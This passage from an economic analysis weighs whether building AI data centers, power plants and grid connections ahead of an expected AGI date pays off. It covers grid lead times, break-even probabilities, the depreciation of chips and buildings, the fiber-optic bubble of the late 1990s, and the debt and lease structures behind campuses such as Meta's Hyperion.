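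The same correction lowers the American figure. Wood Mackenzie's *Solar adds more new capacity to the grid in 2024* reports that solar and storage made up 84% of new American capacity, and batteries generate no energy. (Wood Mackenzie counts 50 GW of new solar alone, which implies a total of at least 60 GW rather than 51. Solar trade figures usually give the direct-current rating of the panels, which is higher than what reaches the grid.) If the 51 GW yields 20% to 25% of its rated output, it adds 10 to 13 GW on average. China's additions are still seven to nine times as large.

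The gap is real, but most of China's new electricity is not for AI. Data centers will account for 6% of the growth in electricity demand in China between 2024 and 2030, and 38% in the United States, according to projections in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race*. China's AI companies are short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and building more solar farms does not fix that shortage. The extra power would matter more if China learned to make enough good chips, because it could then plug them in quickly. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that the Chinese state pays for power projects ahead of demand and accepts that some will fail.

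Experts disagree about how far power limits AI in the United States. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but lacks the connections to deliver it. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and anyone who can pay for the chips can pay for the power. He adds that the existing grid could spare 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. Most data centers do not yet have the equipment and contracts to do this. Chips are also in short supply, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026. An American company with a site but no grid connection is certainly short of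 power, but increasing the national electricity supply would not give it a connection.

### Lead times and what markets have delivered

The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Anyone who wants grid power for 2028 would need to have applied already.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. It had a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*, former energy officials from both parties said that solar panels and batteries are also quick to install. A company that can add power within a year or so has less reason to commit before the date of AGI is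 clear. But its competitors would order the same equipment at the same time. New turbines have been scarce, although SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that many more were becoming available for resale.

Markets have also done more than the fifth premise implies. SemiAnalysis counted more than 5 GW of on-site power deals signed by Microsoft alone in 2026, as of September. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. In Texas, where suppliers earn high prices when power is scarce, batteries went from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025.

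The connection queue is not a market, and it works badly. Grid operators mostly study requests in order of arrival and charge little for a place, so developers file speculative requests. By October 2025, data centers had asked to connect 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Across the country, developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, so that developers with real projects outbid speculators. Such auctions would be worth holding whether AGI came in 2028 or 2048, and they wouldn't require a national target in gigawatts.

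Investors do neglect projects that take a long time to pay off. Most American investors want their money back within three to five years, Fishman says, but a power project can take a decade to build and repay its cost. This is a fair argument for public money in transmission and nuclear power. But a transmission line begun today would open too late for AGI in 2028. The projects that most need government help are therefore useful mainly if AGI comes a few years late, or if other customers want the power.

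### The AGI probability that spending implies

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, made the best-known argument that the proposed spending depends on AGI. In 2025, when companies were discussing 100 GW or even 250 GW for AI, he wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify such investments. He asked readers to imagine the probability of AGI implied by total data center spending and the probability scientists would reach by reasoning from first principles. He thought the two were diverging. In his view, progress had slowed despite larger training clusters, and leading researchers were putting AGI further off, yet companies were spending more.

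Spending on data centers can imply a probability of AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports, so 100 GW could cost $5 trillion. Suppose the data centers would earn back $10 trillion with AGI and only $1 trillion without it. Investors would then break even if the chance of AGI were (5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 44%. If ordinary AI customers would pay back $3 trillion, the break-even chance would fall to (5 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 29%. Better sales of today's AI therefore lower the probability of AGI investors need to break even.

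Companies may also spend defensively, as Sequoia's essay on rivalry explains, in which case their spending overstates how likely they think AGI is.

In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers and AGI, and described a new consensus that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest. There is no such consensus now. In January 2026, his own firm declared that AGI had been achieved, and that year the AI Futures Project's forecasts and METR's evidence from Anthropic pointed to earlier dates. The belief that progress had tapered off was wrong. By July 2026, in *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) attributed a renewed rise in spending to agents that can do long tasks, and thought AI coding offered a clearer way to earn the money back.

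Scientific evidence therefore supports a higher probability of near-term AGI than before, and with better revenue, a given investment can be justified at a lower probability. But spending has also grown. Cahn's 2025 claim concerned 100 to 250 GW, while AI data centers had about 30 GW worldwide at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Revenue from ordinary customers could cover existing capacity but fall far short of covering what companies have proposed.

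### When early building pays

A simple rule puts the disagreement into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives by the date a builder is planning for. Let *C* be the cost of capacity that stands idle because AGI came late, and *L* the loss from building too late when AGI came early. Someone who builds now can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and someone who waits can expect to lose *pL*. Building early is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

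*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

At Huang's price, 10 GW of data centers would cost $500 billion. If AGI comes late and the owners recover 60% of this from ordinary AI customers, *C* is $200 billion. A company might put *L* at $100 billion, the profit it would lose to faster rivals, in which case it should build only if the chance of early AGI is above 67%. Someone who thinks the United States would permanently lose its leading position might put *L* at $10 trillion, about a third of a year's national output, which lowers the required chance to 2%.

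| *L*, loss from building too late | Required probability if *C* is $200 billion | Required probability if *C* is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 67% | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 9% |
| $10 trillion | 2% | 1% |

Under the company's numbers, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2028 should still wait, while under the national security numbers even a skeptic who gives it 5% should build. Builders can estimate *C* from construction prices and the resale value of equipment, probably to within a factor of two or three. Estimates of *L* differ a hundredfold because they depend on whether the first builder keeps its lead, so better forecasts of the date would settle few arguments about building early.

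The size of the loss, *L*, also depends on who bears it. If OpenAI runs short of power and its customers move to Google, OpenAI may lose a great deal of money while the United States loses almost nothing. A government that accepts a company's estimate of *L* will build too much.

*C* depends on what gets built. If 10 GW of power plants cost $30 billion and all of it were wasted, then with the company's *L*, the required probability would be 23% instead of 67%. Most of the money at risk is in the chips, which companies can buy later.

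The rule leaves out the value of waiting for more information and treats the decision as all or nothing. It also takes the date of AGI as given, although the buildout affects it.

### How the buildout moves the date

The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how this time horizon would change if computing power grew more slowly.

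In the model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by *A*, the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. If *E* is the computing used for experiments, *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. Since computing and the time horizon have each grown at a constant rate, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing halves that of the time horizon.

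For example, if the doubling time stayed at seven months, AI would need about three and a half years to get from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work. If computing grew half as fast, AI would need almost seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the AI systems use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers used the computing. The gains leveled off slightly in the largest systems, and the researchers do not consider results from two families decisive.

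One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing slows around 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

The forecast assumes that a shortage of computing, not of researchers, holds back better algorithms, which rules out AI improving itself through software alone. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving the growth of computing would still reduce progress by about 45%. Large numbers of AIs doing research could change it more, and METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence that labor matters as well as computing. The slowdown also has not begun at the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's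 spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

If the model is roughly right, a delay can cause further delay, because investors who lose confidence pay for fewer chips and the shortage of chips pushes AGI further away. Building early also becomes harder to justify. If the chance of early AGI is 30% when everyone builds and 15% when everyone waits, building costs 0.7*C* on average and waiting costs 0.15*L*, so *L* must be at least 4.7 times *C* to justify building. With the chance fixed at 30%, 2.3 times would be enough. Waiting is less risky when it also delays AGI, though this calculation ignores whatever good an earlier AGI would have done. It also applies only if rivals wait, since a country that stopped alone would slow its own laboratories while others kept building.

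### A late breakthrough with the chips already in place

Suppose AGI needs an idea that nobody has until 2033. By then the world may have an enormous stock of AI chips doing ordinary work. If a human-level AI needs ten chips to run, ten million chips could run a million copies as soon as their owners loaded the new software. If someone had had the same idea in 2015, the number of copies could have grown only as fast as factories made the hardware.

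The size of that stock will depend on ordinary demand. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued from 2028 to 2033, quarterly sales would rise about a hundredfold, but companies disappointed by AGI's delay would be unlikely to keep buying at that rate. Chips bought in 2026 would contribute little, because at a 40% annual gain in efficiency they would use about ten times as much energy per calculation as new chips in 2033. Cahn similarly argues against stockpiling computing as the commodity of the future, because the stockpile would lose value before it was needed. The buildings, substations and grid connections would still be useful, because their owners could install new chips within months.

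Such a breakthrough would belatedly rescue investors, but it would leave everyone else less time to test the new systems and adapt to them than if computing had been scarce.

People who worry about AI safety object to hastening AGI. Nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans reliably do what people want, and delay gives researchers more time to work on the problem. On this view, the world as a whole gains if AGI comes late, so *L* may be negative, in which case no probability justifies building early. The AI Futures Project's proposal to hold back superintelligence until 2040 rests on similar concerns.

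Those who favor building early reply that the leader can be more careful if its rivals are far behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers part of this by arguing that safety measures affect the race too little to decide it. That supports testing models more strictly while building continues. It does not show that a country could also halve its construction and keep its lead, and if Whitfill and colleagues are right, a country that did so would lose its lead.

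Another reply is that a pause in construction would only postpone progress and then cause a sudden jump, because researchers would keep improving algorithms and companies would later buy the missing chips all at once. But if AGI still depends on a new idea, building now puts the chips in place for a sudden jump. Slower construction would lower that risk and give safety researchers more time, provided China and the other large builders slowed down too.

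## Which assets keep their value if AGI comes late

The cost of building too early depends on how much of a campus its owner can still use when AGI arrives.

### What counts as a stranded asset

A stranded asset is one that loses its value, or stops earning back its cost, before the end of its planned life. Let *U* be the part of the purchase price that the owner has yet to recover under the original plan, and let *R* be the higher of the asset's future income after running costs and its sale price. If *R* falls below *U* and the owner has no good reason to expect a recovery, the stranded amount is *U* − *R*.

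Suppose a company buys a rack of AI servers for $9 million and plans to recover the money evenly over five years. After two years it still has $5.4 million to recover. If lower prices mean the rack will earn only $1 million a year, after running costs, for the remaining three years, *R* is $3 million and the stranded amount is $2.4 million, ignoring interest. The company should still keep the rack running, because doing so earns $3 million that it would otherwise lose. It should switch the rack off only when the income no longer covers electricity and upkeep.

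Equipment that stands idle for a time may not be stranded. If a substation has no customer for two years, its owner pays two years of interest, but the substation can then operate for decades as planned. Two idle years are a greater loss for a server rack with a planned life of five years, because they use up 40% of it.

If the company sells its rack for $3 million, it loses $2.4 million, but the rack keeps working and the buyer can make money from it at the lower price. Even when all its equipment earns a healthy income, a company can go bankrupt because it borrowed too much or its loans fell due too early, and its lenders and shareholders then lose money.

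### How long each part lasts

Friedman's central worry in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?* is that companies are building thirty-year infrastructure for a kind of computing that might last another five or seven years. Friedman gives no sources for these rough lifetimes, but they fit ordinary engineering practice. Estimates differ most for chips. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, while Nvidia says its customers use four to six, according to the National Law Review.

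| Asset | Useful life | Who else could use it | Can the owner move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 2–3 years (Burry) or 4–6 (Nvidia) | Any company that runs AI models, some scientific computing | Yes |
| Servers | 3–5 years (Friedman); 5–6 in most hyperscalers' accounts | The same customers | Yes, if the new site has suitable cooling |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 15–20 years (Friedman) | Other data centers, some factories | Partly |
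| Buildings | 39 years under US tax rules | Cloud computing, factories, warehouses | No |
| Substations | 30 years or more (Friedman) | Factories, other data centers, battery sites | Only the transformers, at high cost |
| Gas turbines | About 25–40 years, a common planning range | Any electricity customer, if the plant has a grid connection | Small units, yes; large plants, rarely |
| Nuclear plants | 40 years under a first US license, with extensions to 60 or 80 | Any electricity customer | No |
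| Transmission lines | 30 years or more (Friedman) | Anyone the line can reach | No |

The assets that last longest are mostly the ones that the owner cannot move, so their value depends on who else wants power in that place. A gas plant near a growing city can sell to the grid if its data center closes. The same plant beside a remote campus with no grid connection has one customer, and the owner's best option may be to sell the turbines. (Who pays for an underused plant, and what it emits, are separate problems.)

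Friedman thinks AI buildings will be hard to reuse, because nobody can lease a hall designed around Nvidia's H100 chips to a logistics company. One reader replied that a large data center in Chicago began around 1920 as a printing works for catalogs and phone books. Its floors could hold presses weighing hundreds of tons, so they could also hold batteries and server racks, and companies later laid fiber-optic cables along the railway next door. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* makes a similar point about an old mill whose value lay in its power connection, pumps and pipes rather than its walls.

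The Chicago building could be reused because a new industry happened to need heavy floors, power and cables in a big city. A campus in the desert has fewer possible tenants. But a site with a gigawatt of grid power is hard to get in 2026, so another data center company would probably want it even if it had to rebuild the building. If AI demand fell so far that no such company existed, Friedman's pessimism would be more accurate.

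### A 1 GW campus finished in 2027

Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, so the racks would cost about $32 billion, or 69% of the total. Groww puts the servers' share somewhat lower, at roughly 60%, and the broker Bernstein's figures for the previous chip generation, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), imply 58% of a $35 billion total.

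Take Foxconn's campus and suppose that it opens at the end of 2027. About $15 billion goes to everything except the racks. Most of that pays for electrical and cooling systems rather than walls and roof, so a reasonable guess is $9 billion for those systems, $4 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for the substation and grid connection. If each part loses value evenly over its life, this much of the original spending is still usable when AGI arrives:

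| Part | Original cost | Assumed life | End of 2028 | End of 2032 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $32 billion | 5 years | $25.6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Cooling and electrical systems | $9 billion | 18 years | $8.5 billion | $6.5 billion | 0 |
| Buildings | $4 billion | 40 years | $3.9 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Substation and grid connection | $2 billion | 30 years | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
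| Total | $47 billion | | $39.9 billion | $11.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Share of original cost | 100% | | 85% | 25% | 6% |

A gas plant on the site would add perhaps $3 billion. With a thirty-year life, it would raise the last two shares only to 28% and 8%.

If AGI arrives in 2028, the owner's campus will still be nearly new. Even if servers last only three years, the campus will be worth 76% of what was originally spent on it.

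If AGI arrives at the end of 2032, four years late, the first chips will have reached the end of their planned life without ever running the AI that the company bought them for. To avoid a loss on them, the company would need to have earned an average of $6.4 billion a year from ordinary AI customers, after running costs and before interest. A six-year chip life would help a little, leaving 36% of the original spending's value instead of 25%.

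New chips could still make the campus valuable in 2032. If chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, they would do about five times as much computing as the old ones with the same power. But they would cost another $32 billion if prices per gigawatt stayed the same.

The old cooling may not suit newer racks. Bernstein's figures imply about 170 kilowatts of site capacity per rack for Nvidia's GB200 generation, and Foxconn's imply about 280 for Vera Rubin. If racks keep getting hotter, the owner may have to tear out cooling equipment that would otherwise work until the 2040s. Losing all $9 billion of cooling and electrical systems would cut the usable share in 2032 from 25% to 11%.

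By the end of 2045, the owner would have replaced the chips three times, in 2032, 2037 and 2042. Those three refits would cost $96 billion at today's price, twice as much as the original campus. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the owner would have completed five refits, or two if they lasted six years, with another due in 2045 in either case.

But the owner doesn't commit to those refits in 2027. In 2032 it can look at what its customers are paying and replace all the chips, half of them or none. If AGI is forecast for 2028 but arrives in 2045, only one generation of chips and the unused part of the buildings and equipment are therefore at risk. A longer delay makes the original campus less useful for AGI but doesn't necessarily add much to the loss.

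### How fast AI chips lose value

The result for 2032 depends mostly on chip life, which companies must estimate for their accounts. They spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so assuming a longer life lowers yearly expenses and raises reported profits. In 2017 Amazon assumed three years and Alphabet and Microsoft assumed four, according to theCUBE Research. By 2024 all three assumed six years.

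They based these changes mainly on ordinary servers. In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, as Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows. In a filing that Behind the Balance Sheet quotes, Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly AI. It had also taken a charge of about $920 million in late 2024 for retiring equipment early.

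Meta instead extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, as The Dig notes. That lowered its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. Two companies spending heavily on AI moved in opposite directions in the same year, so the server lives they use in their accounts are weak evidence of how long the chips will be worth running.

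Burry estimates that depreciating servers over two to three years would lower reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the example campus, depreciation on $32 billion of servers is $5.3 billion a year over six years and $10.7 billion a year over three. Epoch AI's central estimate for the full yearly cost of a 1 GW site with older Nvidia servers is $8.5 billion, which rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Foxconn's figures imply yearly hardware depreciation of about $7.8 billion, which corresponds to a life of roughly four years for the racks.

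Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a chip's life. Brightman, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), considers a chip obsolete once its income no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. SiliconANGLE (2025) rejects a life of two to three years because chips used to train one model can later serve users. Both could be right about the same chip if, in its fourth and fifth years, it is still worth running but earns too little to repay what it cost.

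Electricity costs alone are unlikely to make owners shut down old chips. Running an H100 at 1 kilowatt costs about 8 cents an hour at the electricity price in Epoch AI's model. In mid-October 2026, customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent one, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An owner with limited grid power may still replace an H100 early, since a new chip could earn more from the same kilowatt. After a disappointing decade for AI, campuses would have spare power, so owners would have less reason to replace old chips. Those chips might then run longer but earn very little.

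GPU rents have both risen and fallen. Cheah's *$2 H100s* described an earlier collapse in H100 rents to about $2 an hour, and one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. The rent for Nvidia's newer B200 also fell from $3.20 to $2.80 during 2025, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*.

Then demand jumped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year H100 contracts had risen to $2.35 by March 2026 and that providers had no spare chips of any type to rent immediately. The head of the price tracker Silicon Data said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for immediate use had risen 15% to 20% since January, even for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. There is less evidence on resale prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* found single H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, close to the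 price of a new one, but sellers do not always get their asking price.

These prices are evidence against the shortest estimates of chip life, because customers are competing to rent six-year-old chips that those estimates would treat as worthless after three years. But the prices come from a shortage, which SemiAnalysis attributes partly to the money that Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories were raising from investors. If AGI came late and investors lost patience, some of those buyers would disappear.

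In November 2026 the market began to weaken. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved.

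*英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis data showing that contract rents for Nvidia's best chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. About 300 MW of computing capacity returned to the market because new American export rules stopped foreign customers from renting it. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower networks, and were still rising steeply for large clusters. He is well informed but has a financial interest, since he sells this capacity and was also trying to rent more.

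The H200s that Anthropic gave up show that an asset can lose its tenant without being stranded. At $5 an hour, a chip rented all year would bring in almost $44,000, probably more than it cost. A long decline in rents would matter much more than a lost tenant. At a constant $1.70 an hour, the 2025 low, a chip rented around the clock for five years would bring in $74,000. If the rent started there and fell by 30% a year, the chip would bring in only $41,000. That is less than the Institute for Progress's figure of $45,000 per H100 for building costs, even before the owner pays for electricity.

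AI companies may not be able to keep paying high rents for chips either. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose during 2026 while the prices customers paid for AI fell. If AI companies are covering the difference with investors' money, today's rents are weak evidence of what the same chips would earn if AGI comes late.

### The fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s

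Optimists often compare the AI buildout to the fiber-optic networks that telephone companies laid before the crash of 2001. Many of the companies failed, but their cables later carried streaming video and cloud computing. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has called AI a "good kind of bubble" for similar reasons, according to *AI uncertainty* (Lawrence, 2025).

Telephone companies also planned around a forecast that proved much too high. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year, which would multiply it by eight. Traffic did grow enormously, but later than the companies expected.

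Telecom companies laid tens of millions of miles of fiber in the United States alone. In 2001 and 2002, the Wall Street Journal reported estimates that customers were using less than 3% of the capacity. If traffic had doubled every year, the rest would have filled in about five years. It took longer because engineers learned to send many colors of light through one strand, which let each strand carry far more data. Much of the fiber stayed dark, with no equipment connected to it, well into the 2000s.

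The 3% figure overstates the waste. Digging the trench costs much more than the fiber, so a company that was already digging had good reason to lay dozens of spare strands. A campus owner does something similar by buying more land or a larger substation than the first building needs. Spare capacity is much more expensive when it means filling empty halls with $32 billion of chips before customers appear.

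Shareholders and lenders lost the most. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, as did Metromedia Fiber Network, which had built cables in and between large cities. Metromedia came back the next year as AboveNet, with far less debt, and the network company Zayo bought it in 2012 for $2.2 billion. The network its first investors had paid for was useful all along. Lawrence notes that data center operators also suffered because their tenants went bankrupt and left bills unpaid.

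Buried optical fiber carries light about as well after ten years as it did when new. Its owner can also multiply its capacity by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end, so better technology made old cables more useful. In a data center, better chips make the old ones less valuable. The chips need replacing as the lasers did, and only the buildings, substations and power lines can be reused like the fiber.

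Less than a third of the example campus is long-lived like fiber. The buyer of Metromedia's network in 2003 got cables with decades of use left. If the campus's owner went bankrupt and sold it in 2032, the buyer would get a building, some aging cooling equipment and a very good grid connection, but would need to spend $32 billion on new chips to fill it.

AI is in a stronger position than fiber was in one respect, because customers were using nearly all the available chips in early 2026 but hardly any of the fiber in 2001. Lawrence expects a correction to restructure the industry without ending demand, and thinks lower prices would encourage more companies to adopt AI. The smaller firms that buy chips and rent them out would be at serious risk of losses. Their customers might benefit from cheap computing, as internet companies did from cheap fiber, but they would have to use it before the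 chips aged.

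## How debt and long contracts turn a delay into losses

A company can go bankrupt because AGI comes late even if its data centers keep most of their value. The company has to reserve computing capacity years ahead, and the payments are due on fixed dates whether or not the revenue has arrived.

### A one-year error

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described this risk in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was near $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic had to order computing for 2027 before it knew whether the growth would last. Amodei said that if the company reserved $1 trillion of computing a year for five years and revenue then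 reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

He gave two other ways to be wrong. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion. If the growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. The last column of this table adds up what the company would lack before its revenue reached $1 trillion a year, if growth continued at the same rate and computing were its only cost:

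| Case | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Gap at that moment, per year | Total gap until revenue catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | $1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Ninefold growth | $800 billion | $200 billion | $11 billion |
| Fivefold growth | $250 billion | $750 billion | $395 billion |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $610 billion |

Amodei's $800 billion case is less hopeless than he suggested. A company still growing ninefold a year would catch up in five or six weeks, and someone would probably lend it the $11 billion it lacked until then. If growth stopped at $800 billion, the company would be $1 trillion short over the five years and would fail. Lenders would have to guess from a few weeks of sales figures whether growth had stopped.

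The one-year delay is much worse because the company would need about $610 billion in outside funding, even though its AI would eventually earn everything the company had hoped for. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia planned to raise $500 billion with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield for AI infrastructure in general.

A company can protect itself by reserving less computing than it expects to need. In another of Amodei's examples, an AI company pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of that computing to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It would break even if sales were a third lower than expected. But if it had expected sales to grow tenfold that year and they grew only fivefold, it would take in $75 billion and lose $25 billion. If the growth came a year late, it would take in $15 billion and lose $85 billion.

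Patel asked why someone who expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners within one to three years was not buying all the computing power he could get. He argued that human wages come to about $50 trillion a year, so a data center full of such AI ought to earn back $5 trillion. If banks and drug companies were slow to adopt the AI, it could start companies or work on better AI. Patel thought Anthropic's caution would suit someone who expected trillions of dollars in revenue in ten years.

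Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. The revenue might take a year or two to follow, or five at the very most. He said a rival that spent $1 trillion a year on computing instead of $300 billion would gain something, but it might go bankrupt before the revenue arrived. He also thought the industry as a whole was buying about as much computing as Patel's argument required. He estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and that this would triple each year, to about 300 GW in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 GW would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

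Patel is right that AI that could do everything a genius does might earn money without waiting for large companies to adopt it. But getting a drug approved or building a factory would still take time, and lenders would expect interest in the meantime. A company that puts a 90% chance on AGI by 2028 therefore has good reason to refuse a contract that would ruin it if AGI came later. This makes Amodei's caution weak evidence that he privately expects AGI later than he says.

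### From the AI company to the insurer

Most AI companies rent much of their computing. They sign take-or-pay contracts with cloud companies such as Oracle or CoreWeave, which require them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. The cloud company shows the contract to lenders as evidence of future income and borrows money to buy chips. It may rent the building from a developer, who has borrowed against that lease. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide for investors by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, treats the lease as the foundation of most data center financing.

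Often, a special-purpose company owns the chips or the building and exists only to hold them and the debt that paid for them. If that company stops paying its lenders, they can take the assets but usually cannot demand money from the parent company unless the parent has given a guarantee. The lenders are banks, bond funds and private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors. Apollo, for example, owns the life insurer Athene, so some of the money it lends comes from people saving for retirement.

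Suppose a cloud company builds the $47 billion campus from the earlier example with $7 billion of its own and $40 billion borrowed at 7%. An AI company promises it $12 billion a year for five years. In the first year the cloud company pays $2.8 billion in interest, repays $6.4 billion of the loan for the chips, and spends perhaps $1 billion on electricity and staff, which leaves $1.8 billion. If AGI is late and the AI company can pay only $10 billion, the cloud company is $200 million short and has to use its savings or ask its lenders for more time.

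The take-or-pay clause entitles the cloud company to the missing $2 billion, but the cloud company cannot collect money that the AI company does not have. It could look for another tenant. However, other AI companies planned around similar dates, so they would be giving up capacity too, and rents would fall. Lending to ten data centers therefore spreads a lender's risk less than it appears to if all ten tenants are waiting for the same breakthrough.

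Loans can also fall due before AGI arrives. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, describes data center leases of 10 to 15 years and loans of up to 30, for buildings whose chips last perhaps five or six. In an interview with Hughes (2026), in *Data center financing*, he called refinancing deadlines a major warning sign. If a loan falls due in 2029 and AGI comes in 2032, the borrower must find a new lender, possibly with old chips as collateral, while investors are disappointed by the delay.

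Arun draws on the economist Hyman Minsky, who sorted borrowers by how they repay. Some earn enough to pay both interest and principal. Others can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one ends. The most fragile have to borrow even to pay the interest. Minsky thought that long booms push more borrowers into the fragile groups, until one shock makes many fail together.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

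In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana by selling bonds. The fund manager PIMCO was the largest buyer. Arun calls this the biggest corporate bond sale in history.

Meta rents the campus and pays for any construction overruns. Under a residual value guarantee, it must also pay the difference if it leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount. For instance, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the best offer were $8 billion, Meta would owe $12 billion. By February 2026, investors were paying $107 for every $100 of the bonds' face value, and Arun thinks they considered the bonds almost as safe as US government debt.

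If AGI comes late, Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss on Hyperion, and the bondholders would probably still get their money. Meta can afford the loss because of its advertising business. A company whose only business is AI could promise to cover the same kind of loss, but it would have the least money when it had to pay.

The AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* objects to such deals because the special-purpose company's debt does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. The institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation of AI companies, wants Congress or regulators to forbid the practice or at least investigate the terms. Its point about disclosure is a good one, because an investor who counts only Meta's reported debt will underestimate what a delay could cost Meta.

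Lenders have pushed other risks onto hyperscalers too. Arun describes a planned deal in which a single loan covers construction and the whole life of the data center, so nobody has to refinance it partway through. The hyperscaler agreed to start paying rent when the building is finished, even if it isn't yet connected to the grid.

### Commitments and borrowing in late 2026

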